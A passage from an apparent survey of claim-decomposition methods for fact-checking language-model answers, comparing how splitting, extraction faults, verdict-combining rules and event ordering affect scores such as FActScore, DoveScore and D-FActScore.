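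TruthfulQA tests for false statements, which is closer to the purpose of claim-by-claim checking. On this benchmark, splitting the answer beat checking it whole by 0.5 to 3.3 points. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two methods differed on only four questions each, too few to rule out chance. For the other two judges, the advantage was statistically significant. So a small benefit remained after Zhang controlled for richer instructions.

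The ASQA result also depends on a strict definition of completeness. Zhang personally relabelled 60 candidates from the three datasets and marked nine of the ASQA half-answers "supported". One of them gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it, which the question hadn't asked for. Under the new labels, splitting the answer beat the rubric by one or two candidates for each of the three judges compared, and splitting the reference came last. One person's labels on 60 candidates can't settle which method is better, but they show that the ranking can reverse when the definition of a good answer changes.

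### Evidence for each part

Zhang's judges had a short reference containing everything they needed. Fact-checkers usually have to find the relevant passage among many articles, and splitting a claim into parts doesn't shorten the articles they have to search.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests how much this matters. The researchers took 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news events, along with news articles from within two days of each event, and split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and highlighted the few sentences that justified the verdict. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then judged whether each rumour was true or false, excluding those that remained unverified.

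The model's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for true and false rumours) was 0.564 when it was given the whole rumour and its articles. The table shows its scores when the rumour was split into sub-claims. In the first column of scores, the model was given the same articles with every sub-claim. In the second, it was given only the sentences highlighted for each sub-claim.

| Verdicts supplied for the sub-claims | Same articles repeated | Own evidence for each |
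|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from annotators | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Verdicts predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |

The reported gain of 0.0625 is the difference between 0.627 and the undivided score. It required human annotators to find the evidence and supply the correct verdict on every part. With the same verdicts but repeated articles, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. Matching the evidence made a bigger difference when a model supplied the verdicts, although those scores appear to come from a smaller test set and aren't strictly comparable with the other rows.

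The Marie Curie example helps show why. Suppose a checker has to judge the claim that her second Nobel Prize was in physics, using her whole biography as evidence. The biography says that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, and a careless checker will take that as support. A checker given only the sentence about the 1911 prize in chemistry is much less likely to make this mistake. If the biography is repeated after each of ten claims, the checker has to search it ten times, and each time it could accept evidence that belongs to another claim.

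However, the model did worse when it had the highlighted sentences without verdicts on the parts (0.549) than when it had the undivided rumour. The researchers suggest that it struggled to put the fragments back together.

For MMM-Fact, a fact-checking dataset, the researchers had neither human verdicts on the sub-claims nor evidence matched to each one. They took 1,181 complex claims with six to ten sources apiece, split each claim into about two parts, and repeated all the sources after each part. Macro-F1 fell by 0.0672, from 0.755 to 0.688, and splitting introduced about twenty errors for each one it corrected. A similar test on COVID-Fact, where each claim has a single source, found a drop of 0.011, which could easily be due to chance. In ordinary use, a fact-checking system is closer to the MMM-Fact setup than to the one where annotators highlighted sentences, unless its search can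 select evidence as well as the annotators did.

### Combining the verdicts

Tran, Mai and Le (2026) report the most favourable results for splitting in *CREDENCE*. Their system has a model split a claim, then uses fixed rules to find dropped names and numbers, duplicates, and parts that still contain more than one statement, and repairs the list where needed. They measured the effect on fact-checking with a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B that they had trained to compare claims with evidence. The table gives its accuracy on five public datasets.

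| Dataset | Undivided | CREDENCE split | FActScore-style split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

CREDENCE helped on all five datasets, but by about 2 points or less on three of them. Most FEVER claims are already short, so there is little to split. The FActScore-style split lowered accuracy on three datasets. Tran and colleagues attribute this to over-splitting and lost details, much as Hu and colleagues do.

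The paper is inconsistent about how the verdicts on the parts are combined into a verdict on the claim. Its description of the experiment gives a majority rule, where the most common verdict wins, but its explanation of the SciFact result relies on a stricter rule, where every part must pass. In one SciFact example, two claims about the gene variant APOE4 share two well-supported parts and differ in a third. One says that the variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons, and the other says that it causes it. Under the majority rule, the false claim passes because two of its three parts are supported. Tran and colleagues' explanation for their biggest gain therefore works only under the strict rule.

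The strict rule could also have raised the SciFact score by refuting more claims, even if the checker was no better at judging parts. In the SciFact set as described, 64 claims were supported and 124 refuted, so a checker that refuted everything would have been right 66% of the time, well above the 54% scored without splitting. Refuting more often can't explain the whole gain, because the split version reached 80%, but the published accuracies don't separate this effect from better judgment of the parts.

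Other rules have problems too. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the parts' scores, which gives extra weight to low ones, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. They didn't use the lowest score alone because a single checking error could then decide the verdict. With ten parts, nine scored at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.34 and the text fails. With 35 parts, about as many as in one of ChatGPT's biographies, a single 0.05 among scores of 0.95 gives 0.63, so the text would pass even though the checker had found the error.

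### Agreement between human annotators

The closest comparison for human checkers is in *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which studied 120 summaries, each around 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three annotators rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source, using a 100-point scale for the stories and a 5-point scale for the articles. Three annotators also marked every clause-sized unit of each summary as faithful or not, and the share of faithful units became the score.

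Judging by unit brought the annotators' scores closer together. On a common 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. For a third set of article summaries, from models that the researchers had stopped from copying long phrases, it fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Judging by unit and judging whole summaries ranked the summarising systems in the same order. Krishna and colleagues recommend judging by unit because annotators' scores vary less and it shows where the errors are.

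Annotators can agree more closely without finding more errors. Two people who each reject two units out of twenty give the same score of 90%, even if they reject different units. Three people who all overlook the same false statement agree perfectly about it. Averaging over many units also reduces the spread of scores by itself. If annotators ignored the text and marked each of twenty units at random, with an 80% chance of calling it faithful, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. That is half the standard deviation for the editors who read story summaries and rated each one as a whole.

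Some of the improvement may also come from other differences between the conditions. The whole-summary ratings for the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators. People can interpret a rating of 70 out of 100 differently, whereas the share of faithful units has a fixed meaning. The unit-level annotators also saw highlighted passages in the source.

Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy for unit-level checking. They planted errors in 50 units by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Without highlights, annotators judged 93% of the units correctly. Nobody took the same test with whole summaries, so the result doesn't show whether checking units is more accurate. Each planted error was also contained in a single unit, and unit-level checking should be best at catching errors of that kind.

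Judging the units was also slow, with a median time of 41 seconds per unit, or about 14 minutes for a summary of twenty units. Having annotators judge a random half of the units preserved most of the ranking of summaries but raised the spread between annotators by 30% to 40%. That may be acceptable for scoring a system, but someone relying on one particular summary could easily miss its only error.

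### When splitting helped

Splitting helped most when a claim combined several statements, one of them false, and the checker had trouble judging the claim as a whole. SciFact is the clearest example. Splitting single sentences and already simple claims helped little, and further splits mostly added noise. The same split helps a stronger checker less, so the benefit may shrink as models improve, unless the texts they check also become harder.

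The parts also had to keep the original meaning, and the checker needed evidence relevant to each one. For the rumours, there was a clear gain only when people had supplied both the evidence and the verdicts. The rule for combining verdicts had to let one false part count against the whole without rejecting the whole after every false alarm.

These results all concern errors in what an answer says. For missing content, Zhang's judges did better with a rubric than with a list of the answer's claims, and on ASQA they did better still with a list of the reference answer's claims. The most important comparison for human checkers is still missing, since LongEval did not test whether a reader with a fixed amount of time finds more errors by checking the parts than by checking the whole.

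## How the checker's own decomposition changes the verdict

How a fact-checking system divides a finished answer into claims can change the score, even when the text and the evidence stay the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) shows this by running several extractors on the same sentences. In one of these sentences, GPT-4 wrote that the mathematician John Nash had an early aptitude for mathematics and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject in 1948 from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.

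With the WiCE prompt, the extracting model produced four claims: one about Nash's aptitude, one for each degree (with its subject, university and year), and one about the university's new name. With the FActScore prompt, it produced nine, several of which repeat an earlier claim and add a detail. One is that he earned both degrees in mathematics, the next adds the university, another adds the university's new name, and the last adds the year.

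Suppose GPT-4 had got the year wrong, or had written that the degrees were in physics, and everything else in the sentence was true. Counting from the published lists, a checker that made no mistakes would give these scores:

| How the sentence was divided | Claims | Score with wrong year | Score with wrong degree subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 5 | 80% | 80% |
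| FActScore prompt | 9 | 89% | 33% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 9 | 67% | 56% |
| By hand | 12 | 83% | 83% |

On the FActScore list, six claims mention the subject of the degrees and only one mentions the year, so getting the subject wrong lowers the score six times as much as getting the year wrong. The all-must-pass rule avoids this problem because every list contains at least one false claim, so the sentence fails whichever list is used.

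The differences partly average out over longer texts. Wanner and colleagues scored 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The average score was between 33.0% and 35.3% with the five extractors that prompt a language model to split the text, and 24.1% with one that splits sentences by grammatical rules. The rule-based extractor split sentences badly, and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences. For example, it turned Nash's two degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". GPT-4 ranked third among the models with this extractor, but first with all the others.

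The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. Two of the prompts had different instructions but the same examples, and they produced identical lists for the Nash sentence.

### Five faults in a list of claims

The table shows five ways an extractor can misrepresent an answer. The first four examples come from Microsoft's *Claimify*, a post about the extractor Metropolitansky and Larson built, and the last comes from Wanner and colleagues.

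| Fault | In the text | In the list | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped claim | Some experts expect 300% inflation in Argentina, and others expect more. | Only the 300% forecast | Nobody checks the higher forecasts. |
| Lost qualifier | The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers against members that break its rules. | It has supported trade barriers. | A true statement looks false. |
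| Unclear reference | Afghanistan has faced challenges like Libya's. | The same words, without the account of Libya's floods | The checker doesn't know what to look up. |
| Invented fact | The U.N. found that contaminated water had made people ill. | The U.N. found contaminated water. | The checker judges a finding that the answer didn't report. |
| Split too finely | A mention of civil rights | "Rights are civil" | The checker looks for evidence of something nobody would write down. |

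Dropping a qualifier can cause a false alarm in one answer and a missed error in another. It makes the true statement about trade barriers look false. But if an answer claims that a drug is safe for all patients and the extractor writes only that the drug is safe, the checker may accept a false statement.

Qualifiers matter especially in medical advice, which often holds only under a condition. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer telling a patient that, if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows those tests better. GPT-4o-mini, using FActScore's prompt, extracted the claims "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", although the answer had raised this only as a possibility. A third claim kept the recommendation to see a specialist but dropped the condition.

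Huang and colleagues prompted the extractor to keep such conditions. They then labelled the claims each method extracted from three answers. A language model had produced these answers by expanding doctors' replies to questions on Reddit.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid claims | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Claims missing a condition or other modifier | 17 | 4 | 0 |

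Nearly all the claims VeriScore extracted from the three answers were valid, but it found only a third as many valid claims as MedScore did. Three answers are too few for precise rates, but the pattern is clear enough. VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers in the full dataset.

It also extracted nothing from a Yahoo answer about the quickest way to lose weight, which suggested starving oneself and mentioned laxatives before adding that quick weight loss is never healthy. An empty list contains no false claims, so this answer would pass the all-must-pass rule unless the system treated an empty list as a warning. Huang and colleagues exclude such answers from their averages. The remaining answers, judged against medical literature, scored 45% with FActScore's claims, 63% with MedScore's and 65% with VeriScore's.

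### Sentences with more than one meaning

An extractor can also invent a fact by choosing one reading of an ambiguous sentence. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one.

Claimify works in four stages. It first splits the answer into sentences and collects context for each, such as nearby sentences and headings. A language model then removes unverifiable content. Next, the model looks for ambiguities and tries to resolve them from the context. If it can't, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and excludes it. In the last stage, the model writes claims from the remaining sentences.

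In Microsoft's case study, the whole sentence about contaminated water was excluded because the model couldn't tell whether the U.N. or the writer had drawn its closing conclusion, that the finding highlighted a need for better water management. This reduced coverage, because the sentence also contained a clear, checkable statement that the water had made people ill. A person can still see from the label which sentence needs reading.

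Microsoft's definition of coverage requires the list of claims to include everything verifiable in the answer and leave out everything unverifiable. In Microsoft's own tests, Claimify balanced these two goals best among six extractors, including VeriScore and SAFE, and 99% of its claims followed from their source sentences. The 99% figure doesn't rule out lost qualifiers, because a weaker claim follows from a stronger one. In the case study, the answer said climate change played a "pivotal role" in creating food insecurity, but Claimify's claims mention only "a role", so they would still pass if "pivotal" were an exaggeration.

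The case study also shows how resolving a vague reference can add content. Claimify produced six claims from the sentence comparing Afghanistan and Sudan with Libya, including one that Afghanistan has had challenges related to contaminated water. The writer may have meant that, but the sentence mentions only similar challenges.

### Restoring context without adding claims

Adding context to a claim (decontextualisation) works against the aim of putting one fact in each claim. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example "He was a director", which could be about anyone. With context added, it might become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The new claim names its subject but is false, even though Tarantino is a director.

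They give the checker both the short claim and the expanded version, with an instruction to judge only the short one. In one case, the short claim was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun a wrestling career, and the expanded version gave him another wrestler's real name. The checker rejected the claim when given only the expanded version but accepted it when given both.

They tested several arrangements on the same 6,000 biographies:

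| What the checker judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short claims alone | 33.0% |
| Claims split first, then expanded | 46.0% |
| Sentences expanded first, then split | 44.6% |
| Short claims with context alongside (four versions) | 41.5% to 61.5% |

In a closer comparison of short and expanded claims, expansion changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun with a name, so many of the original rejections were probably false alarms caused by a "he" or "she" the checker couldn't identify. Vagueness can also hide an error. The claim that "she" wrote for her school's newspaper passed, but failed once the expanded version named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

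The study has no human verdicts to compare with these scores, so it can't show which arrangement is most accurate. Some of the increase could come from a more lenient checker. Expanding sentences before splitting them can also raise scores by producing the same background claim several times, but removing duplicates lowered the highest score only from 61.5% to 59.2%.

### Matching the level of detail to the checker

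How finely to split may depend on who is checking. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure a claim's level of detail by its atomicity, defined as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts in the claim}).$$

A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, a claim with two has atomicity 1, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. Despite the name, a higher number means a coarser claim. Atomicity −1 is for fragments with almost no information, such as "String exists", taken from a claim about a poetry collection called *The String*.

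Researchers merged or split FActScore's human-checked facts to make claims of different sizes, then gave the claims to several small models. They measured each model's confidence on a claim as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims containing four facts.

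Lu and colleagues then developed DyDecomp, a method that trains a small network, with 4.7 million parameters, to determine how finely to split claims for a given checker. For each claim in a queue, the network either leaves it alone or has a larger language model split it in two. The new claims join the queue, and the process ends when the network splits nothing further. During training, the network is rewarded when the checker is more confident about the new claims than it was about the old one.

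On PerplexityAI's claims with two or four facts, DyDecomp raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over fixed prompts. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, it did worse than all four fixed prompts. When the checker had retrieved evidence, DyDecomp's accuracy on those claims was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the fixed prompts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the network can raise confidence without improving accuracy, which they attribute to the checker's limits.

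The published results suggest another explanation, which is that the checker may have rejected every claim with some of the fixed prompts. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, six of the twelve results for fixed prompts are exactly 83.5%, and on PerplexityAI's, five of the twelve are exactly 39.2%. Different prompts would be likely to give identical scores if the checker was rejecting everything. If so, these figures are the shares of claims that were false, so ChatGPT's claims were mostly false and PerplexityAI's mostly true. A method that made the checker accept more claims would then gain on PerplexityAI's and lose on ChatGPT's, as DyDecomp did.

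*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains the extractor itself. An 8-billion-parameter model first learns to imitate splits made by a model fifty times larger. Training then rewards it for correct formatting, for lists of claims that lead the checker to the right overall verdict, and for claims that meet a quality checklist. Before writing claims, the model must identify relationships in the sentence, such as cause or attribution, that the claims should preserve. The table gives averages over six test sets.

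| Extractor | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| Distill and Align | 8.14 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 64.7% | 65.9% |

The extractors that produced the most and the fewest claims did worst, which fits the idea that a checker can get too many parts or too few. However, the results aren't directly comparable, because DyDecomp used a different checker and a different model for splitting, and some of the FActScore and VeriScore results come from an earlier study by Hu and colleagues.

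The long answers from Bing Chat also distort the averages. FActScore's prompt produced about 73 claims per answer on this set, compared with at most 18 on any other. All four methods were close to guessing on these answers, with balanced accuracy between 50% and 56%. With DyDecomp, the checker accepted 94% of the supported answers and caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The paper reports a macro-F1 of 67.6% for this result, but a checker that catches so few unsupported answers can reach at most about 56%, so balanced accuracy is the safer measure here.

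One version of the experiment rewarded the extractor only for formatting and the checker's result, which also led to coarser lists of claims. Macro-F1 rose on biographies like those the extractor had trained on, but on FELM, which it had not trained on, the average number of claims fell from 5.1 to 3.4 and macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. Adding the imitation stage and the quality checklist brought the number of claims back to 5.2 and recovered most of the loss in macro-F1.

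### Noticing that a list is incomplete

Any test for completeness has to compare the claims with the original answer. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. It was 20.0 for the WiCE prompt, 31.7 for FActScore's and 42.3 for their own. Their prompt includes examples they split by hand into properties of one thing and relations between two things, following Bertrand Russell's account of atomic facts.

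A higher count can mean that the list covers more of the text, but an extractor can also raise it by repeating itself. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, makes this objection and proposes three measures to use together:

- **Completeness** is the probability, as estimated by a language model, that the claims taken together support the whole original text.
- **Correctness** is the share of claims that the original text supports. This guards against an extractor that changes a false statement into a true one, for example by writing 2015 for Katherine Johnson's medal when the biography gave 2014.
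- **Semantic entropy** measures how varied the claims are. The method puts claims with overlapping meanings into clusters and computes

$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in cluster $C$. Four unrelated claims score $\log 4$, and four paraphrases of one claim score zero. An extractor that returned the original text unchanged would do well on completeness and correctness but would also get zero here.

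Completeness is the measure that could reveal a dropped claim. To train the model that estimates it, Huang deleted claims from complete lists. The trained model classified 99% of test examples correctly across the three measures, but Huang had made those examples the same way as the training data. On MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 72%, below all four general models in the comparison. It may have learned to spot a missing claim but not a missing "if" or "because".

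A sentence from which the extractor takes no claims is also a warning sign, and it takes less work to detect. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues count whole answers with no claims, and a system could apply the same check to each sentence. This check would miss sentences that the extractor had only partly covered. In Microsoft's case study, for example, a simple prompt extracted three claims from the sentence about Argentina's inflation but left out the severe economic hardship that the inflation had caused. A person can look for such gaps by crossing out every phrase in the answer that a claim covers and reading what remains.

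All of these tests compare the list with what the answer says. A checker can also write questions about what the answer implies, as in *Generating Literal and Implied Sub-questions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a chatbot writes that crime in a city fell by 20% after a new mayor took office. The literal questions are whether crime fell by 20% and whether the fall came after the mayor took office. Implied questions might be whether crime was already falling and whether it fell just as much in neighbouring cities. If all four answers are yes, the sentence is true, but the mayor deserves much less credit than it suggests.

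Writing such questions takes some knowledge of the subject, which a weak checker may not have. The checker will also find it harder to tell when a list of implied questions is complete, because it can't compare the list with the text.

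## True claims that add up to a false account

A list of claims can cover everything an answer says, and every claim on it can be true, while the answer still leaves readers with a false belief. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happened last year at a fictional hospital, and it replies:

> Northgate Hospital introduced a new patient-records system. Waiting times in its emergency department reached a ten-year high. Three senior nurses resigned. The hospital's director left her job.

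According to the hospital's records, waiting times peaked in January, the nurses resigned over them in February, and the hospital brought in the new system in March to shorten the waits. The director retired in June, as she had announced a year earlier. Many readers would wrongly conclude that the new system slowed the department down and that the nurses and the director left because of it.

FActScore would extract four claims, find support for each in the hospital's records, and score the answer 100%. The all-must-pass rule would also accept the answer. Decontextualisation wouldn't help, because the answer contains no dates to add to the claims. A more careful checker wouldn't help either, because all four verdicts are already correct.

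*RCMN* (2026), a taxonomy of misleading public messages, has a category for this called "unsupported inference". The individual statements in such a message may be accurate, but the message encourages a conclusion, often about a cause, that the evidence doesn't justify.

True claims can add up to a false account without anyone intending to deceive. In *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022), Zhang, Wan and Bansal studied 1,600 news summaries from systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences from an article. One summary of a story about Mount Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. Annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries, but most of the problems were pronouns or linking words that had lost their context. Only 1.1% of the summaries had a false link like the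 Everest one, and another 4.9% misled readers in some other way. These systems are older than today's chatbots, whose rates may differ.

### Facts about different people with the same name

Readers of a biography assume that every sentence is about the same person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee show that language models can break this assumption by merging people who share a name. They took 500 names from Wikipedia that each belong to several people (4.6 on average), retrieved five short passages for each name, and had language models write a biography from those passages. One biography gave the explorer John Hemming the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. It had a FActScore of 100%, as did the blended biography of Dick Hanley.

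Chiang and Lee's modified score, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about one individual. For each group, it finds the person whose Wikipedia page best matches the facts, then checks the whole group against that page alone. If $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group of facts in response $y$ and $C_i$ is the page chosen for it, the score is

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_i \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i].$$

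The Hemming biography drops to 71%. The table gives human scores for 100 paragraphs from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference (points) | People a reader would count | People the facts describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the passages. But it was worse at keeping different people's facts separate, and the ranking reversed once that was counted. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it mentioned. Annotators agreed on how many people a paragraph seemed to describe in at least 90% of cases, so readers seem to judge in much the same way whether claims are about the same person.

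Chiang and Lee also automated the score, using GPT-3.5 to group the facts and ChatGPT to check them. The automatic version counted the people accurately but found a smaller drop from FActScore to D-FActScore. For Llama, the drop was 8.9 points instead of 16.4, so a checker designed to detect this one fault missed almost half of its effect.

D-FActScore takes fairly little work because it tests only whether facts belong to the same person and needs only one page per group. It can't test other relations. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Chiang and Lee leave errors of this kind to future work.

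### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced MontageLie, a benchmark of texts much like the hospital answer. The texts are based on 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order, and an algorithm then shuffled the list by a controlled amount. The model rebuilt the story one event at a time, and at each step it was told that the new event had happened after everything so far. When given the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the false order.

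The amount of shuffling is the share of pairs in the wrong order:

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of events. The hospital answer moves the records system from third place to first, which reverses two of its six pairs and gives 0.33. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty, from 0.80–0.90 (the easiest to detect) down to 0.05–0.15. The hospital answer would fall in the second-hardest level.

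Two annotators, one of them a co-author, checked 200 of the shuffled texts. At every level, they judged that at least 96% changed the meaning of the original and at least 98% left the events intact.

Zheng and colleagues gave evaluators the original episode or book text and tested whether they scored true summaries above shuffled ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a true summary scores higher than a shuffled one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

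| Evaluator | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, facts and event order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore was guessing, as its design would predict. DoveScore is the researchers' own method. It separates events from descriptive facts such as "Octopuses have three hearts" and checks each one against the source. A model then sorts the events that passed into two timelines, one according to the source and one according to the text. Because the model sorts by when events happened, a summary with a clearly marked flashback shouldn't lose points. The final score is

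$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, and $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two timelines. The hospital answer contains only events, all of them supported, so it would score 67% instead of 100%.

Checking event order raised AUC by 14.8 points over FActScore, about 30% of the distance to a perfect score. But DoveScore scored only one point higher than the same model reading the whole text, and scored lower at the hardest level. The whole-text judge was at a disadvantage because it rated texts on a five-point scale and its instructions didn't mention the order of events. With a better prompt, it might have beaten DoveScore overall.

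Reading the whole text also worked better with larger models. Among the Qwen3 models, average AUC rose from 50.9% with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5% with 32 billion, so current frontier models would probably do better still. A stronger model can't fix FActScore, because it would only confirm more reliably that each fact is true.

DoveScore gives every reversed pair the same weight. In a story with ten events, swapping a cause with the effect that immediately follows it reverses one pair out of 45 and lowers the score by about 2 points, even if the swap shifts the blame to the wrong person. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* objects more broadly that methods like this still represent an answer as a list of facts with one extra measure attached.

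### Adding the relations to the list

One solution is to add each relation to the list as a separate claim, as with the reason for Curie's 1903 prize. This works when the answer states the relation, and several methods from 2026 do something similar.

The extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* names relations before it writes claims. It works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, and may miss relations that span sentences, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments don't test the naming step separately, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

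*ElementCheck* avoids some of the problem by splitting less. It maps how a sentence connects people and things, including by cause and time, and splits the sentence only if the map is disconnected or contains long chains. The checker receives the full sentence either way, including any "because" in it. The hospital answer would still pass, since its links lie between sentences. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), a model turns a complex claim into atomic claims, a logical formula that joins them, and a list of any causal links. The checker then at least receives the links that the model identified.

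If the answer doesn't mark which claims are linked, a thorough checker has to consider every pair, and $n$ claims have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The table assumes that each judgement takes 41 seconds, the median that Krishna and colleagues measured for units of a summary. It also assumes the 3% false-alarm rate used earlier for single claims.

| Claims | Pairs | Time for claims alone | Extra time for pairs | Sound answer rejected, claims alone | Sound answer rejected, claims and pairs |
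|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 45 | 7 minutes | 31 minutes | 26% | 81% |
| 35 | 595 | 24 minutes | 6.8 hours | 66% | over 99.9% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because deciding whether one event caused another is usually harder than confirming that both happened. Causation also has a direction, so ten claims allow 90 possible statements of the form "A caused B". Some false impressions arise only from three or more claims together.

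Checking only neighbouring claims would cut 45 pairs to nine, but in the hospital answer it would skip the link between the records system and the nurses' resignations, which are two sentences apart. Another shortcut is to compare only claims that resemble each other. *ArbGraph* (2026) uses a similarity threshold to do this when looking for conflicts among claims from retrieved documents. A threshold that is too low adds spurious relations, and one that is too high misses important ones. Similarity is useful for finding contradictions because contradictory claims tend to be about the same thing. It is less suited to finding implied causes, because a records system and a director's departure have little in common.

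To put events in time order, DoveScore's model sorts the whole list at once instead of comparing pairs. Zheng and colleagues chose this method to save computation, but they leave open how much accuracy it loses.

### Links that nobody states

No sentence in the hospital answer contains "because" or "as a result", so an extractor that listed "The new records system lengthened waiting times" would attribute to the chatbot a claim it never made. Rules for good extraction forbid such additions. *Distill and Align*, for instance, requires every claim to follow from the original sentence with nothing added. This prevents invented claims, but it also excludes implied ones. *SoK* likewise warns that a decomposition can preserve what a text says and still lose what it implies.

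Readers supply such links all the time. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao give an example in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026): "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most people take this to mean that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

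They propose "claim expansion", in which a language model lists the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim, a checker tests each one, and the claim's score depends on how many hold up. For the hospital, the model might list the inferences that the new system lengthened the waits, that the nurses resigned over it, and that the director was forced out. All three would fail. The budget determines the length of the list, so the number of checks need not grow with the number of pairs. Claim expansion would also catch the false impression about the director. DoveScore would miss it because her departure is already in its correct place at the end.

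Chan and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they warn that the model may produce irrelevant or made-up inferences. Any inference that no real reader would draw could lead a checker to flag a sound answer by mistake.

A test would also need people to agree on what a text implies. When Zhang and colleagues labelled news summaries, they left out links with no linking word because these were rare in their data and they expected them to be too ambiguous to label. One reader of the hospital answer may see an accusation against the records system, while another sees four pieces of news. Adding the dates would correct the false order for both readers, but the dates alone wouldn't show that the director's retirement had been planned for a year.

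## Answers that score well by leaving claims out

Claim-by-claim scores such as FActScore measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Leaving something out doesn't lower this score and can easily raise it. The biography of Katherine Johnson, with its wrong medal year, scored 78% against the web. It would score 100% if it were cut to its first sentence, which says that she was a mathematician who worked at NASA.

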